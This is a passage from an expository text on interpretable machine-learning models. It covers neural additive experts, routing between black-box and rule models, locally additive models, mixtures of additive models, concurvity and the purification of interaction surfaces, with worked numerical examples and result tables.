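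The effect of d may also differ from case to case, which the partially linear model doesn't allow. According to *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024), the coefficient can still be interpreted when the model's additive form is wrong. If the effect is θ(x), partialling out estimates a weighted average of θ(x), with more weight on cases where d is harder to predict. Suppose half the cases have an effect of 1 and a residual variance of d of 3, and the other half have an effect of 3 and a residual variance of 1. The estimate approaches (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/4 = 1.5, although the simple average effect is 2.

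The choice of flexible learner can matter as much as sampling error. Ahrens and colleagues reanalyzed data from an online job platform to estimate how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job, using the text of the job descriptions to account for differences between tasks. Reasonable choices of learner gave substantially different estimates, some of which would lead to different economic conclusions. The theory requires learners that become accurate quickly enough as the sample grows, and standard software with default settings may not provide them. Ahrens and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several learners and checking how much the estimate changes.

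## Can a user choose how much structure to keep?

The hybrid models in the previous sections have a fixed division between a readable part and a flexible part. Other methods have a setting that gradually moves the whole model from a readable form toward a flexible one. Depending on the method, the setting controls how much a feature's effect can vary between cases, what share of cases get a readable prediction, or how many regions of the data have their own curves.

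### From a curve to a band

A neural additive model has one subnetwork per feature. In neural additive experts, the design that Xiong and colleagues propose, each feature has several subnetworks, called experts. An expert for age takes only age as input, so its output is a curve gₖ(age). A *gate* takes all the features as input and gives the age experts positive weights that sum to 1. The contribution of age is the weighted average

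o(age) = Σ wₖ(x) · gₖ(age)

and the prediction is a constant plus one such contribution per feature. Because the weights depend on the whole case, two people of the same age can have different contributions. Both contributions must lie between the lowest and the highest expert curve at that age.

The user can adjust a penalty, λ. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times the average squared distance between each expert and the mean of the experts for its feature. When λ is large, the experts for a feature are nearly identical, so their weights hardly matter and the model is close to additive.

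Xiong and colleagues measure how additive a trained model is by computing, for each feature,

Var(E[oⱼ | xⱼ]) / Var(oⱼ)

This is the share of the variation in a feature's contribution that the feature's own value explains. They add a small constant to the explained and total variances, so that the ratio is defined even when a contribution never varies, then average the ratio over all features, which gives 1 for a purely additive model.

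The paper also proves that the design includes every additive model with continuous curves, since one expert per feature is enough. It proves that with enough experts the design can approximate any pairwise additive model as closely as desired, and that the trained model becomes additive as λ grows without limit. The paper also states that the additivity score never falls as λ rises, but the proof in its appendix shows only that the spread among the experts never increases and that the score approaches 1 in the limit.

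The second theorem relies on building a product u(x₁)·v(x₂) from two experts for the feature x₁, C·u(x₁) and −C·u(x₁), where C is larger than any value of |v|. If the gate gives the first expert weight w, the contribution is (2w − 1)·C·u(x₁), which equals the product when w = ½(1 + v(x₂)/C). Sums of such products can approximate any continuous surface, but each product takes two more experts. With this construction, a feature that interacts with seven others could need 15 experts. The main experiments use four per feature, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the tested models can represent every pairwise effect.

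### What the user sees as the penalty falls

One of the simulations uses the function

y = x₁ − ½ + x₂ · sin(4πx₁) + noise

where x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the noise has a variance of 0.01. The three parts of the outcome have variances of 0.083, 0.5 and 0.01. The sine term is a pure interaction, because it averages to zero over x₂ and also over x₁. The best additive model is therefore the straight line x₁ − ½, which explains 0.083/0.593, or about 14%, of the variance. The neural additive model that Xiong and colleagues trained on these data did produce a nearly straight line.

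With several experts, half of the curves for x₁ can be x₁ − ½ + a·sin(4πx₁) and the other half x₁ − ½ − a·sin(4πx₁), with the gate choosing between them according to x₂. A larger a captures more of the interaction but increases the penalty. If the contribution of x₂ stays at zero, the total that training minimizes is

(1 − a)²/2 + 0.01 + λa²/4

which is smallest at a = 1/(1 + λ/2). The table shows what follows from this simplified calculation, next to the additivity scores that Xiong and colleagues measured.

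| Penalty λ | Band for x₁ at x₁ = 1/8 | R² | Additivity, calculated | Additivity, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.38 to 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.57 | – |
| 0.1 | −1.33 to 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.597 |
| 1 | −1.04 to 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.709 |
| 10 | −0.54 to −0.21 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.000 |
| Unlimited | −0.38 | 0.14 | 1 | – |

With a very large penalty, the user sees a straight line for x₁. As the penalty falls, the line widens into a band. The band is widest where the sine is +1 or −1 and has zero width at x₁ = 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, where x₂ makes no difference. The trained models were more additive than the calculation implies, possibly because changing the weights of almost identical experts barely affects the error, so training may never separate them.

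The example also shows that features that contribute nothing can inflate the average additivity score. Without a penalty, x₁ scores only 0.14, but x₂, which contributes nothing in this solution, scores 1, so the average is 0.57. Adding eight irrelevant features with zero contributions would raise the average to 0.91 without changing any predictions. The scores of individual features are therefore more informative than the average.

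On California house prices, a moderate penalty costs almost nothing:

| Penalty λ | Additivity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removes only about 5% of the model's advantage in squared error over its own additive version, and raising it from 0 to 10 removes almost half. At λ = 10, the model is less accurate than all four pairwise models that Xiong and colleagues tested on the same data. At λ = 100, it is additive but slightly less accurate than models designed to be additive, such as EBM without interactions.

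The same λ can also produce very different amounts of structure, depending on the number of experts. In a separate set of runs with λ = 10, the RMSE was 0.577 with two experts per feature, 0.507 with four, 0.477 with eight and 0.451 with sixteen. The penalty averages over the experts, so in a large group a few can probably stay far from the rest without raising it much. A user who changes the number of experts has to choose λ again.

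### Is one plot per feature enough?

Xiong and colleagues argue that their model needs only one plot per feature, while a pairwise model also has a surface for every pair. This is correct for a single prediction, which is always a sum of one number per feature. Each feature's contribution also stays within its band for any combination of the other features, including combinations absent from the training data.

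But the plots don't show why a contribution falls where it does within its band. In the simulation, x₂ determines whether a case with x₁ = 1/8 gets a contribution of 0.63 or −1.38, yet the plot for x₂ would be flat, and a reader would conclude that x₂ doesn't matter. The plots also aren't unique. The model could assign the same interaction to x₂, with weights that depend on x₁, and make identical predictions. The plot for x₁ would then be a straight line, and the plot for x₂ would be a band.

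In a variant of the model, each gate takes only its own feature as input, so other features can't affect that feature's contribution. This makes the model additive and its plots complete. The variant's RMSE on house prices was 0.553, compared with 0.451 for the full design, and its squared error on the song-year data was 85.6, compared with 78.7. Both of the variant's scores are typical of additive models. The two versions tied on the income data, where interactions add little. The method's accuracy advantage over additive models therefore comes from the information that the one-feature plots leave out. On house prices, the part of the gate that links features has about 33,000 adjustable numbers.

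Users can see some of this information by plotting pairs of features. For example, a plot of longitude with latitude shows why the band for longitude is wide between −120 and −119 degrees. Coastal areas at these longitudes raise the predicted price, and other areas may lower it. With eight features there are 28 such plots, as many as in a full pairwise model. Unlike a pairwise model's surfaces, they don't add up to the prediction, because the gate combines all the features nonlinearly.

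### Sending easy cases to a readable model

Another approach leaves both models as they are and changes which cases each one handles. In *Hybrid Predictive Models*, Wang and Lin (2021) start with a trained black box that predicts a yes-or-no outcome and build a readable model to replace it for some cases. Like Ferry and colleagues' system, theirs routes each case to one of the two models, and its *transparency* is the share of cases that the readable model handles.

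In one version, the readable model consists of two lists of rules. A case that meets any rule on the first list gets a "yes". A case that meets only a rule on the second list gets a "no", and all other cases go to the black box. A randomized search adds and removes rules to minimize

error rate + α₁ · (number of conditions) − α₂ · transparency

The two weights set the trade-offs. With α₂ = 0.1, a gain of ten percentage points in transparency offsets a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. With α₁ = 0.001, a rule on the "yes" list must cover at least one training case in a thousand to be worth including.

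The other version uses a linear score with two thresholds. Cases above the upper threshold get a "yes", cases below the lower one get a "no", and those in between go to the black box. Moving the thresholds closer together increases transparency. Both versions need only the black box's predictions on the training data, so an organization could add either to a vendor's model without knowing how that model works.

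The loss of accuracy compared with the black box alone follows a simple formula:

loss = transparency × (black box's accuracy − readable model's accuracy, both on the routed cases)

A system can therefore be highly transparent at little cost if many cases are easy enough for both models. Wang and Lin varied α₁ and α₂ to trace how accuracy changes with transparency on four datasets:

| Dataset | Best black box (accuracy) | Best readable model (accuracy) | Accuracy as transparency rises |
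|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.862 | 0.850 | Almost flat up to 50%, then falls |
| Juvenile delinquency | 0.904 | 0.909 | Rises slightly up to about 80%, then drops quickly |
| Coupon acceptance | 0.774 | 0.678 | Falls steadily |
| Police stop-and-frisk | 0.702 | 0.686 | Falls steadily |

The best readable model for predicting delinquency is a linear model with 303 nonzero coefficients, which Wang and Lin consider practically a black box. When two short rules were combined with XGBoost, the rules handled 80% of cases and the whole system was 90.6% accurate. XGBoost alone was 90.4% accurate, a difference of one or two people among about 800 test cases.

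Transparency doesn't measure which kinds of predictions come with a readable reason. One of the census systems uses two rules, with nine conditions in total, to handle 71.6% of cases. One rule covers people aged 41 or younger who have no capital gains, work under 40 hours a week and aren't married to a civilian spouse. The system's accuracy is 85.0%, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone. By the formula, the rules are about 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the black box on the cases they handle. However, both rules predict a low income. Every prediction of a high income comes from the black box, so people who receive one can't get a readable reason for it.

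A single decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves was also 85.0% accurate on the census data, and its predictions are readable for every person in the data. The routing system has fewer conditions to read but isn't more accurate. On heart disease data from 12,907 patients, a linear model with 19 coefficients also outperformed some of the routing systems in both AUC and transparency. Wang and Lin respond that some users find a weighted sum too complicated and would still prefer rules. Routing seems most useful on data like the coupon dataset, where the black box is far more accurate than any readable model.

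### A separate curve for each region

Routing makes the explanation depend on the case by choosing between two whole models. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead chooses between curves, separately for each feature. In a *locally additive model*, a feature can have several curves, and a small decision tree on the other features determines which one applies:

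f(x) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ^(region of the other features)(xⱼ)

In the bike-rental model, the hour has one curve for working days and one for days off. At 8 a.m. it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Users can adjust the maximum depth of the trees. With a maximum depth of d, a feature has at most 2ᵈ curves, and a depth of zero gives an ordinary additive model.

The fitting procedure first trains a flexible learner, by default XGBoost, and calculates how each feature's effect in that model varies between rows. For each feature whose effect varies a lot, it grows a tree that divides the rows into regions where the effect is more uniform. It keeps only the trees that clearly help an additive model reproduce the flexible learner's predictions, and then fits all the curves to the original outcomes. An interaction that the flexible learner missed can't appear in the final model.

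Each feature has its own tree, so a few curves can produce many combinations. Three features with two curves each give eight additive models. Fitting the eight models separately would leave each with about an eighth of the data, but with one tree per feature, each curve can use about half.

The researchers compared the locally additive model, at a depth of two, with other models on 24 datasets. They counted a win only if the difference in average score was larger than the standard deviation across the test folds. Against EBM without interactions, the locally additive model won on 11 datasets and tied on 13. Against pairwise EBM, it won on one, tied on 12 and lost on 11. It lost to XGBoost on 15 of the 24. The next table shows the median share of the gap between the additive model and XGBoost that the locally additive model closed on the datasets where XGBoost was better.

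| Maximum depth | Most curves per feature | Gap closed, numeric outcomes | Gap closed, yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 37% | 31% |
| 3 | 8 | 49% | 41% |

At a depth of two, the models had about eight more curves than an additive model, while pairwise EBM had 14 or 15 surfaces. Having fewer parts came with lower accuracy on almost half of the datasets. Greater depth can improve accuracy when interactions are strong. On bike rentals, a depth of six closed 85% of the gap to XGBoost, compared with 62% at a depth of two, but it roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader has to follow.

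The locally additive model works best when an effect switches between a few distinct patterns. In a simulation where the signs of two features determined the curve of a third, the model had an R² of 0.990. Pairwise EBM had 0.711 because it can't represent a three-feature interaction. When the true function contained a smooth product of two features, pairwise EBM was slightly better (0.972 against 0.958), because the locally additive model had to approximate the product with four separate curves.

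A plot for one feature can still be incomplete. In the bike-rental model, temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 a.m. and another for later hours. Moving a case from 6 to 7 a.m. therefore changes both the hour's contribution and the temperature curve that applies. The switch in curves adds a further change of 36 to 334 rentals, depending on the other features, and the hour plot marks where it happens with a dotted line and an arrow. Neural additive experts have the same kind of hidden dependence, but here the reader knows where it occurs and which condition causes it.

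In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how predicted bike rentals change with the hour. They got 54% right with the simpler plots of a locally additive model and 34% right with those of a pairwise model. The researchers didn't balance the order of the two conditions, so practice may explain part of the difference.

### A separate additive model for each cluster

A locally additive model divides the data differently for each feature. A mixture of additive models uses one division for all the features. *Generalizing Neural Additive Models via Statistical Multimodal Analysis* proposed an early neural version, because a single additive model merges several different relationships into one curve. Huang, Li and Yu (2025), in *Cluster-Based Generalized Additive Models Informed by Random Fourier Features*, build a mixture from spline curves in four steps:

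1. Train a flexible learner that predicts with a weighted sum of many waves whose frequencies are initially random.
2. Record how much each wave contributes to each training row's prediction, and compress these contributions into a few numbers per row.
3. Group rows with similar numbers into clusters. Rows near a boundary can belong partly to several clusters.
4. Fit an additive model to each cluster, and predict with an average weighted by cluster membership.

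Suppose a house belongs 70% to one cluster and 30% to another. If the first cluster's income curve adds 0.4 to the predicted price and the second's adds 0.1, income contributes 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31 to the final prediction.

The setting is the number of clusters, which Huang and colleagues choose by validation error along with the number of compressed values. The mixture was more accurate than a single additive model on all six of their datasets. On two of them, they also compared it with mixtures of linear models whose clusters came from a neural network:

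| Model | House prices (RMSE) | Bike rentals (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two mixtures of linear models | 0.570 | 60.9 |
| Mixture of additive models | 0.489 | 52.5 |

These errors are close to those of pairwise EBM, which had an error of 0.492 on house prices in tests by Xiong and colleagues and 49.4 on bike rentals in tests by Koike, although the data were split differently. On several other datasets, including airfoil noise, the flexible learner from the first step was still clearly more accurate than the mixture.

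The mixture has many curves but no surfaces. Both models in the table use eight clusters, so the house-price model, with eight features, has 64 curves, and the bike-rental model, with 13 features, has 104. A full pairwise model of house prices would have eight curves and 28 surfaces.

Readers also need to know why a case belongs to a cluster, and the curves don't show this. In the house-price model, the memberships come from a learner with 4,000 waves. Changing one feature of a house can change its memberships, and therefore the contributions of all its other features. Huang and colleagues partly solved this problem for this dataset by forming the clusters from latitude and longitude alone. The clusters then became bands roughly parallel to the coast, which a reader can recognize on a map. The RMSE was 0.489 instead of 0.501, a difference within the margin of error, so the simpler clusters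 did not visibly reduce accuracy.

### What each setting controls

| Method | The setting changes | The reader inspects | The plots or rules leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive experts | How much each effect can vary | One band per feature | What moves an effect within its band |
| Routing | The share of cases with a readable prediction | Rules or a linear score | The entire calculation for all other cases |
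| Locally additive model | The number of regions for each feature | A few labeled curves per feature | The exact size of some jumps between regions |
| Mixture of additive models | The number of clusters | One curve per feature and cluster | How a case gets its cluster memberships |

The simulated function x₁ − ½ + x₂·sin(4πx₁) illustrates the difference between a band and a set of regions. A depth-one locally additive model can represent it exactly, with one curve of x₁ for x₂ = 1 and another for x₂ = −1. Neural additive experts can make the same predictions, but the user sees a band that doesn't show which value of x₂ goes with which curve. If x₂ were continuous, the gate could adjust the effect of x₁ smoothly, while the locally additive model would need more and more regions to approximate the change.

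The settings also spread the loss of readability differently across people. At 70% transparency, a routing system gives most people a complete reason and the rest none, which would not be acceptable to a lender that must explain every rejection. The other three methods give everyone one contribution per feature, but every explanation may be incomplete. Someone who mainly wants to check a model before using it may find labeled regions the most practical of the four because they show which conditions change an effect, though they are less accurate than a pairwise model on many datasets.

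## What can a user read from each kind of component?

Slopes, curves and surfaces each answer different questions about a model, but a flexible remainder answers few. The table compares six kinds of component in a model with p features. The last column lists what a reader can't learn from each component, even when it is fitted well.

| Component | What a reader sees | Question a reader can answer | Number of parts | What stays hidden |
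|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | A slope | How much does one more unit change the prediction? | p slopes | Bends, thresholds and interactions |
| Spline curve | A smooth curve | How much does this value add, and where does the effect rise or fall? | p curves | Interactions, and jumps that the smoothing removed |
| Per-feature neural network | A smooth or jagged curve | The same as for a spline | p curves | Interactions, and how different the curve would look after another training run |
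| Pairwise surface | A heat map or contour map | How much do these two values add together? | Up to p(p − 1)/2 surfaces, besides the curves | Interactions among three or more features, and the total effect of either feature |
| Forest remainder | One number per case | How much did the forest add here, and which training rows did it average? | One output from hundreds of trees | The shape of any feature's effect |
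| Network remainder | One number per case | How much did the network add here, and how would a tiny change to this case alter that amount? | One output from thousands of weights or more | The effect of any larger change, and which features act together |

For yes-or-no outcomes, the height of a curve is in log-odds, so its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. A contribution of 0.5 raises a 10% risk to about 15.5%, but a 50% risk to about 62%. With more than two classes, some models use one curve per feature for all classes and multiply it by a separate coefficient for each class, as *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) describes. The reader then needs the coefficients as well as the plot. For example, if a curve has a coefficient of 2 for one disease and −1 for another, a feature value that raises the score for the first disease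 lowers the score for the second.

A linear term always moves the prediction in the same direction as its input increases. A spline can bend, and the analyst controls how much, mainly by setting the number of simple pieces in the curve and the strength of a penalty (*Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, 2026). A nearly straight curve may therefore reflect the settings rather than the data. A neural curve in the three-layer design described earlier has about 6,400 fitted numbers, but a reader can see how the input affects the prediction from the plot alone.

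A remainder that uses many features at once has no such plot. Importance scores such as MDI+ can rank the features a forest uses, but they don't give the direction of an effect.

### One feature in eight plots

Pairwise surfaces are harder to use than their number suggests, because the effect of one feature is spread over several of them. In a pairwise model of bike rentals from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, the hour of the day has one curve and seven surfaces. A purely additive model would give the change in predicted rentals between 8 and 10 a.m. as the difference between two heights on one curve, but in the pairwise model the change depends on the seven other features. On working days it lies between −430 and −257 rentals for the middle 90% of rows, and on days off between +54 and +215.

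It also becomes harder to tell whether predictions rise or fall. To find out whether predicted rentals fall every hour from 6 to 11 p.m., the planner would have to combine the curve with every row of every surface. The researchers did this by computer and found that predictions fall throughout those hours on 97% of working-day rows and 78% of day-off rows, but someone looking at the plots would be unlikely to find those figures.

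A pairwise model also does not give each feature a separate contribution. If the surface for hour and temperature adds 50 rentals, the model does not determine how much of the 50 is due to the hour. A reader can still say that the pair adds 50, which may be enough to check a single prediction.

### Different curves with the same predictions

Even a purely additive model can have several sets of curves that make identical predictions. This happens when one feature, or a combination of features, predicts another. Statisticians call the problem *concurvity*.

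Suppose a hospital records each patient's deviation from normal body temperature and a severity score equal to the absolute value of that deviation. Each patient's risk, in points, equals the severity score. The table shows three additive models applied to four patients. In each sum, the first number is the contribution of the deviation and the second is that of the severity score.

| Deviation | Severity | Model A | Model B | Model C | Predicted risk |
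|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 + 2 | 2 + 0 | 6 − 4 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 + 2 | 2 + 0 | 6 − 4 | 2 |

A doctor would conclude from Model A that the deviation doesn't matter, and from Model B that the severity score doesn't matter. In Model C, the curve for severity shows risk falling as severity rises. The three models make the same prediction for every possible patient, so test error can't distinguish them. The doctor wouldn't find the problem by checking ordinary correlations either, because the correlation between the two features is exactly zero.

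Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant c and functions g₁, …, gₚ, not all zero, such that

c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

on every training row. An analyst can add any multiple of this sum to the model's curves without changing a prediction. In the example, g₁ is the size of the deviation and g₂ is minus the severity score. Shifting every curve to average zero, as many programs do, fixes the constants but leaves this freedom in place. In real data the equation usually holds only approximately. The competing models then make slightly different predictions, and chance can decide which one the training produces.

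Siems and colleagues trained neural additive models on California house prices from 60 random starting points. The importance of longitude, latitude, number of bedrooms and number of households varied widely between runs. In the averaged curves, the contributions of households and population largely canceled each other out. Median income, which is mostly unrelated to the other features, had almost the same curve every time. A conventional spline model of the same data also had curves with large uncertainty.

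A hospital dataset can contain the same problem by design. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) fitted a model that included both the total score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and the separate scores that make up the total. Each score had its own risk curve, so a doctor who wanted to know how consciousness affected the predicted risk had to read all of these curves together.

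### What it costs to separate the curves

Siems and colleagues propose a penalty on correlated contributions. Training minimizes the prediction error plus λ times

R = average of |correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ)|

over all pairs of features. In the temperature example, the two contributions in Model C have a correlation of −1, so the penalty counts heavily against it. In Models A and B one contribution never varies, so there is nothing to penalize. The method therefore rules out the model with the misleading downward curve but can't choose between the other two.

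An experiment with two features, only one of which affected the outcome, showed the same limit. When the features were identical, the penalized model used only one of them and was as likely to use the wrong one as the right one. When their correlation was 0.9, it used the right one more often. A moderate penalty removed the overlap between identical features without reducing accuracy.

Accuracy fell more on the house-price data, where the penalty that Siems and colleagues chose raised the test RMSE from about 0.58 to 0.64. In tests by Xiong and colleagues on the same data, adding pairwise surfaces to additive EBM improved accuracy by roughly the same amount. In a related comparison on validation data, the average correlation between contributions fell from around 0.2 to 0.05 while the RMSE rose from 0.59 to 0.66. On the Adult income data, the contributions were nearly uncorrelated even without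 a penalty, so there was less reason to use one.

Dropping redundant features is a simpler remedy, but a dropped feature may contain information of its own. Siems and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that additive models with very few features can miss patterns in the data and treat minorities unfairly. On house-price data, they also tried penalizing the size of the contributions, which removed more features than the correlation penalty did and erased finer details of the remaining curves.

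Concurvity is easier to notice in a time series, where every component is a function of the same variable. Siems and colleagues fitted a daily and a weekly pattern to artificial data. With few terms per pattern, the components were separate but the fit was poor. With 400 terms each, the fit was nearly exact, but the plots showed large, rapid swings in one pattern that the other canceled. On tabular data, the canceling curves have different horizontal axes, so a reader can easily overlook the cancellation unless the software reports a measure such as R.

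### Effects that move between curves and surfaces

In pairwise models, the surface for two features can also contain any curve in either feature alone, so the fitting procedure can move a main effect into the surface or back out of it.

Suppose two drugs, A and B, are harmless alone but add 4 points to a patient's risk when taken together. The table shows three versions of one pairwise model. Each sum lists the constant, the main effect of A, the main effect of B, and the value of the surface.

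| Drugs taken | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 0 + 4 + 4 − 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
| A only | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 4 + 0 − 4 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 4 − 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 | 0 |

In Version 1, neither drug has an effect on its own, but the combination is dangerous. In Version 2, each drug seems to add 4 points and the surface is never positive, so a reader who looked mainly at the curves would call both drugs dangerous.

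Purification, the step-by-step averaging that Lengerich and colleagues devised, turns both into Version 3 if half of the patients take each drug and the two choices are independent. Taking drug A then has a main effect of 2 points (the difference between +1 and −1), which is its average effect over patients who do and don't take B. The surface contains only the effects that the individual curves can't represent.

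If only 10% of patients take drug B, the average effect of A is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points instead of 2, although the model's prediction for each patient is unchanged. A purified curve therefore depends on the population as well as the model. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true distribution of the features the right one to average over. Because analysts seldom know it, the researchers tried three substitutes: equal weights for all combinations of values, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of both. The choice sometimes changed the curves dramatically.

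An ordinary product term raises the same difficulty. In the formula y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the coefficient of x₁ is 1, but one more unit of x₁ adds 1 to y only when x₂ is zero. If x₂ averages 10 in the data, one more unit of x₁ adds 11 on average.

In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the unpurified surface for latitude and longitude peaked in the Pacific Ocean. The peak came from the separate influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas and disappeared after purification. Lengerich and colleagues also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that courts have used in bail decisions. After purification, the main effects in the boosted trees agreed much better with those in other additive models.

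EBM fits its curves before its surfaces, which keeps most main effects in the curves. On intensive-care data, purification hardly changed EBM's curve for age, but it did change the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that was involved in many interactions. Fitting the curves first therefore doesn't remove the need for purification.

Purification is fast and does not reduce accuracy. Each round at least halves the amount left to move, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. The main-effect curves sometimes become rougher, because irregularities that were hard to see in the surfaces move into them.

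Researchers can also misread interactions. An earlier study concluded from five simulated genetic datasets that random forests are poor at finding interactions. Lengerich and colleagues purified the five formulas behind the data. One had no interaction, and the other four had equally strong interactions, although the main effects in one were three times as strong as in another. They concluded that forests find an interaction more easily when its features also have strong main effects.

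### Shapes where there are no data

A curve covers the whole range of a feature, but its shape comes from the fitting method where there are few or no training rows. Dimitriadis and colleagues found this in two of the spline models they plotted. In a model of soccer players, the surface for height and release clause (the sum another club must pay to end a player's contract early) bent sharply in regions with no players. In a model of concrete strength, the curve for superplasticizer, an additive that makes wet concrete flow, did the same.

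Surfaces are more vulnerable than curves because there are fewer rows in each cell of a surface than in each interval of a curve. If 1,000 rows are divided into ten intervals per feature, an interval contains 100 rows on average, while a cell formed by two features contains ten. When the two features are correlated, many cells are empty. The expensive houses in the Pacific were in such an empty region.

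Tree-based curves have a similar problem. The software that Hegselmann and colleagues used divides each feature into bins with roughly equal numbers of patients. A bin can cover a wide range of values if few patients fall in that range, and the extreme values in such bins got risk scores that made little sense. Some bins in ranges with many patients were too narrow to see.

The remedy is to plot the data along with the curve. Dimitriadis and colleagues draw a histogram of the training rows behind each curve and mark the rows as dots on each surface, so a reader can ignore any shape that the data don't support. Hegselmann and colleagues used histograms while preparing their model, and examining the risk curves led them to remove 157 implausible measurements. Error bands that widen where data are scarce give a similar warning. These displays don't change the predictions, so they don't reduce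 accuracy. But the model will still use the unsupported part of a curve for a new patient whose values fall there. A hospital could have the software flag such patients.

### Are additive models readable by definition?

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, urge caution in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses. Their main reason is that a plot shows one of several possible explanations, and the usual remedies may leave only one without giving any reason to believe it.

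Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with seven simulated features. Only three of them, X₁, X₅ and X₆, affect the outcome directly, but X₅ is almost exactly the square of X₃. They trained neural additive models on three sets of features:

| Features in the model | Test RMSE | Spread over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅ and X₆ | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃ and X₆ | 0.539 | 0.009 |

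The noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, so all three models are close to the best possible score. The difference between the last two rows is about as large as the variation between runs. Someone who saw only the last model would have a clean, stable plot for X₃ and no sign that X₅ has any effect. Even if a method always returned the same one of these models, the reader could still draw the wrong conclusion.

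They also test the correlation penalty on a function of two features with a correlation of 0.9:

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

Increasing the penalty reduced the correlation between the two fitted curves, but the contributions still depended on each other nonlinearly, so Zhang and colleagues suggest penalties that measure every kind of dependence. The example is also less damaging than it seems, because an upward curve could be a correct reading of the function. Zhang and colleagues describe the individual effects as downward slopes of −0.1, but the minimum of two features also contains individual effects. If the features were independent and normally distributed, the purified curve for x₁ would rise over the lowest 90% of its values.

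How much this matters depends on the purpose. Zhang and colleagues think one model that behaves predictably may be enough for automating a decision. For learning about the world, they recommend giving experts several models with nearly equal accuracy, so that the experts can choose among them using knowledge the data don't contain. A bank that only has to explain how its formula scored an applicant can honestly use any of the equivalent models, as long as it reports the one it used.

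Koike's objection to irregular shapes would apply even if the curves were unique, because an auditor has to compare each shape with what is known about the subject. To fit the plots of a Titanic model into one figure, Koike had to cut the number of surfaces to half the number of features, which is a tenth of the software's default.

Simpler shapes are possible. In Koike's own model, eight numbers describe each hill or dip completely: its height, the two coordinates of its center, its angle, and four widths, one for each direction from the center. For one Titanic passenger, the constant and the three surfaces add up as follows:

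−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.920

This log-odds score is equivalent to a survival probability of about 13%. Nearly all of the score comes from the second surface, a dip centered on older passengers in third class. A historian can check that dip against records of low survival in that group, which would be much harder with an irregular surface.

Koike's model is simpler, but it was less accurate than additive EBM on four of the six datasets described earlier. The shape it imposes can also be wrong. For example, one hill can't describe both the morning and evening peaks in working-day bike rentals, and modeling both peaks takes two surfaces for the same pair of features. Koike leaves concurvity among the surfaces for later work, so a simple hill may still be one of several equally good explanations.

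Simplifying a curve doesn't always reduce accuracy. Lengerich and colleagues report preliminary results in which smoothing the rough curves left by purification slightly improved some predictions on test data, probably because the trees had fitted noise. The simplifications that Yang and colleagues made to their boosted trees reduced accuracy very little. An analyst can therefore try a simpler version first and measure how much accuracy it loses.

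### Reporting the share of the readable part

In a hybrid model, a perfectly legible curve may account for only a small part of the prediction. Test error can't reveal this, but the spread of the predictions can, since

Var(f) = Var(s) + Var(r) + 2·Cov(s, r)

After orthogonalization, the structured component s and the flexible component have zero covariance on the training rows, so the variance of the predictions f is the sum of the two components' variances. The structured component's share is then Var(s)/Var(f), the ratio that Medina-Olivares and colleagues computed for credit models.

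Two hypothetical models of house prices have the same test error, the same slope of $2,000 per square meter, and predictions with the same standard deviation of $100,000. They differ only in the share of the structured component.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the structured component | 90% | 20% |
| Standard deviation of the structured component | $95,000 | $45,000 |
| Standard deviation of the remainder | $32,000 | $89,000 |
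| Chance that a house 20 square meters larger gets the higher prediction | 81% | 62% |

The last row compares two houses that are alike in the other structured features. The slope adds $40,000 more to the larger house's predicted price, and the remainders then shift both predictions. The calculation treats the two remainders as independent and normally distributed. In Model A, a buyer who relied on the slope would usually rank the houses as the full model does. In Model B, the buyer's ranking would match the full model's only somewhat more often than chance, even though a report listing the slope and the test error would look the same for both models.

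When the share is high, the user can also delete the remainder of Model A and measure the test error again. If the error barely rises, the user can have a fully readable model. If it rises a lot, the remaining 10% of the variance contains something important, perhaps a strong interaction that affects few houses.

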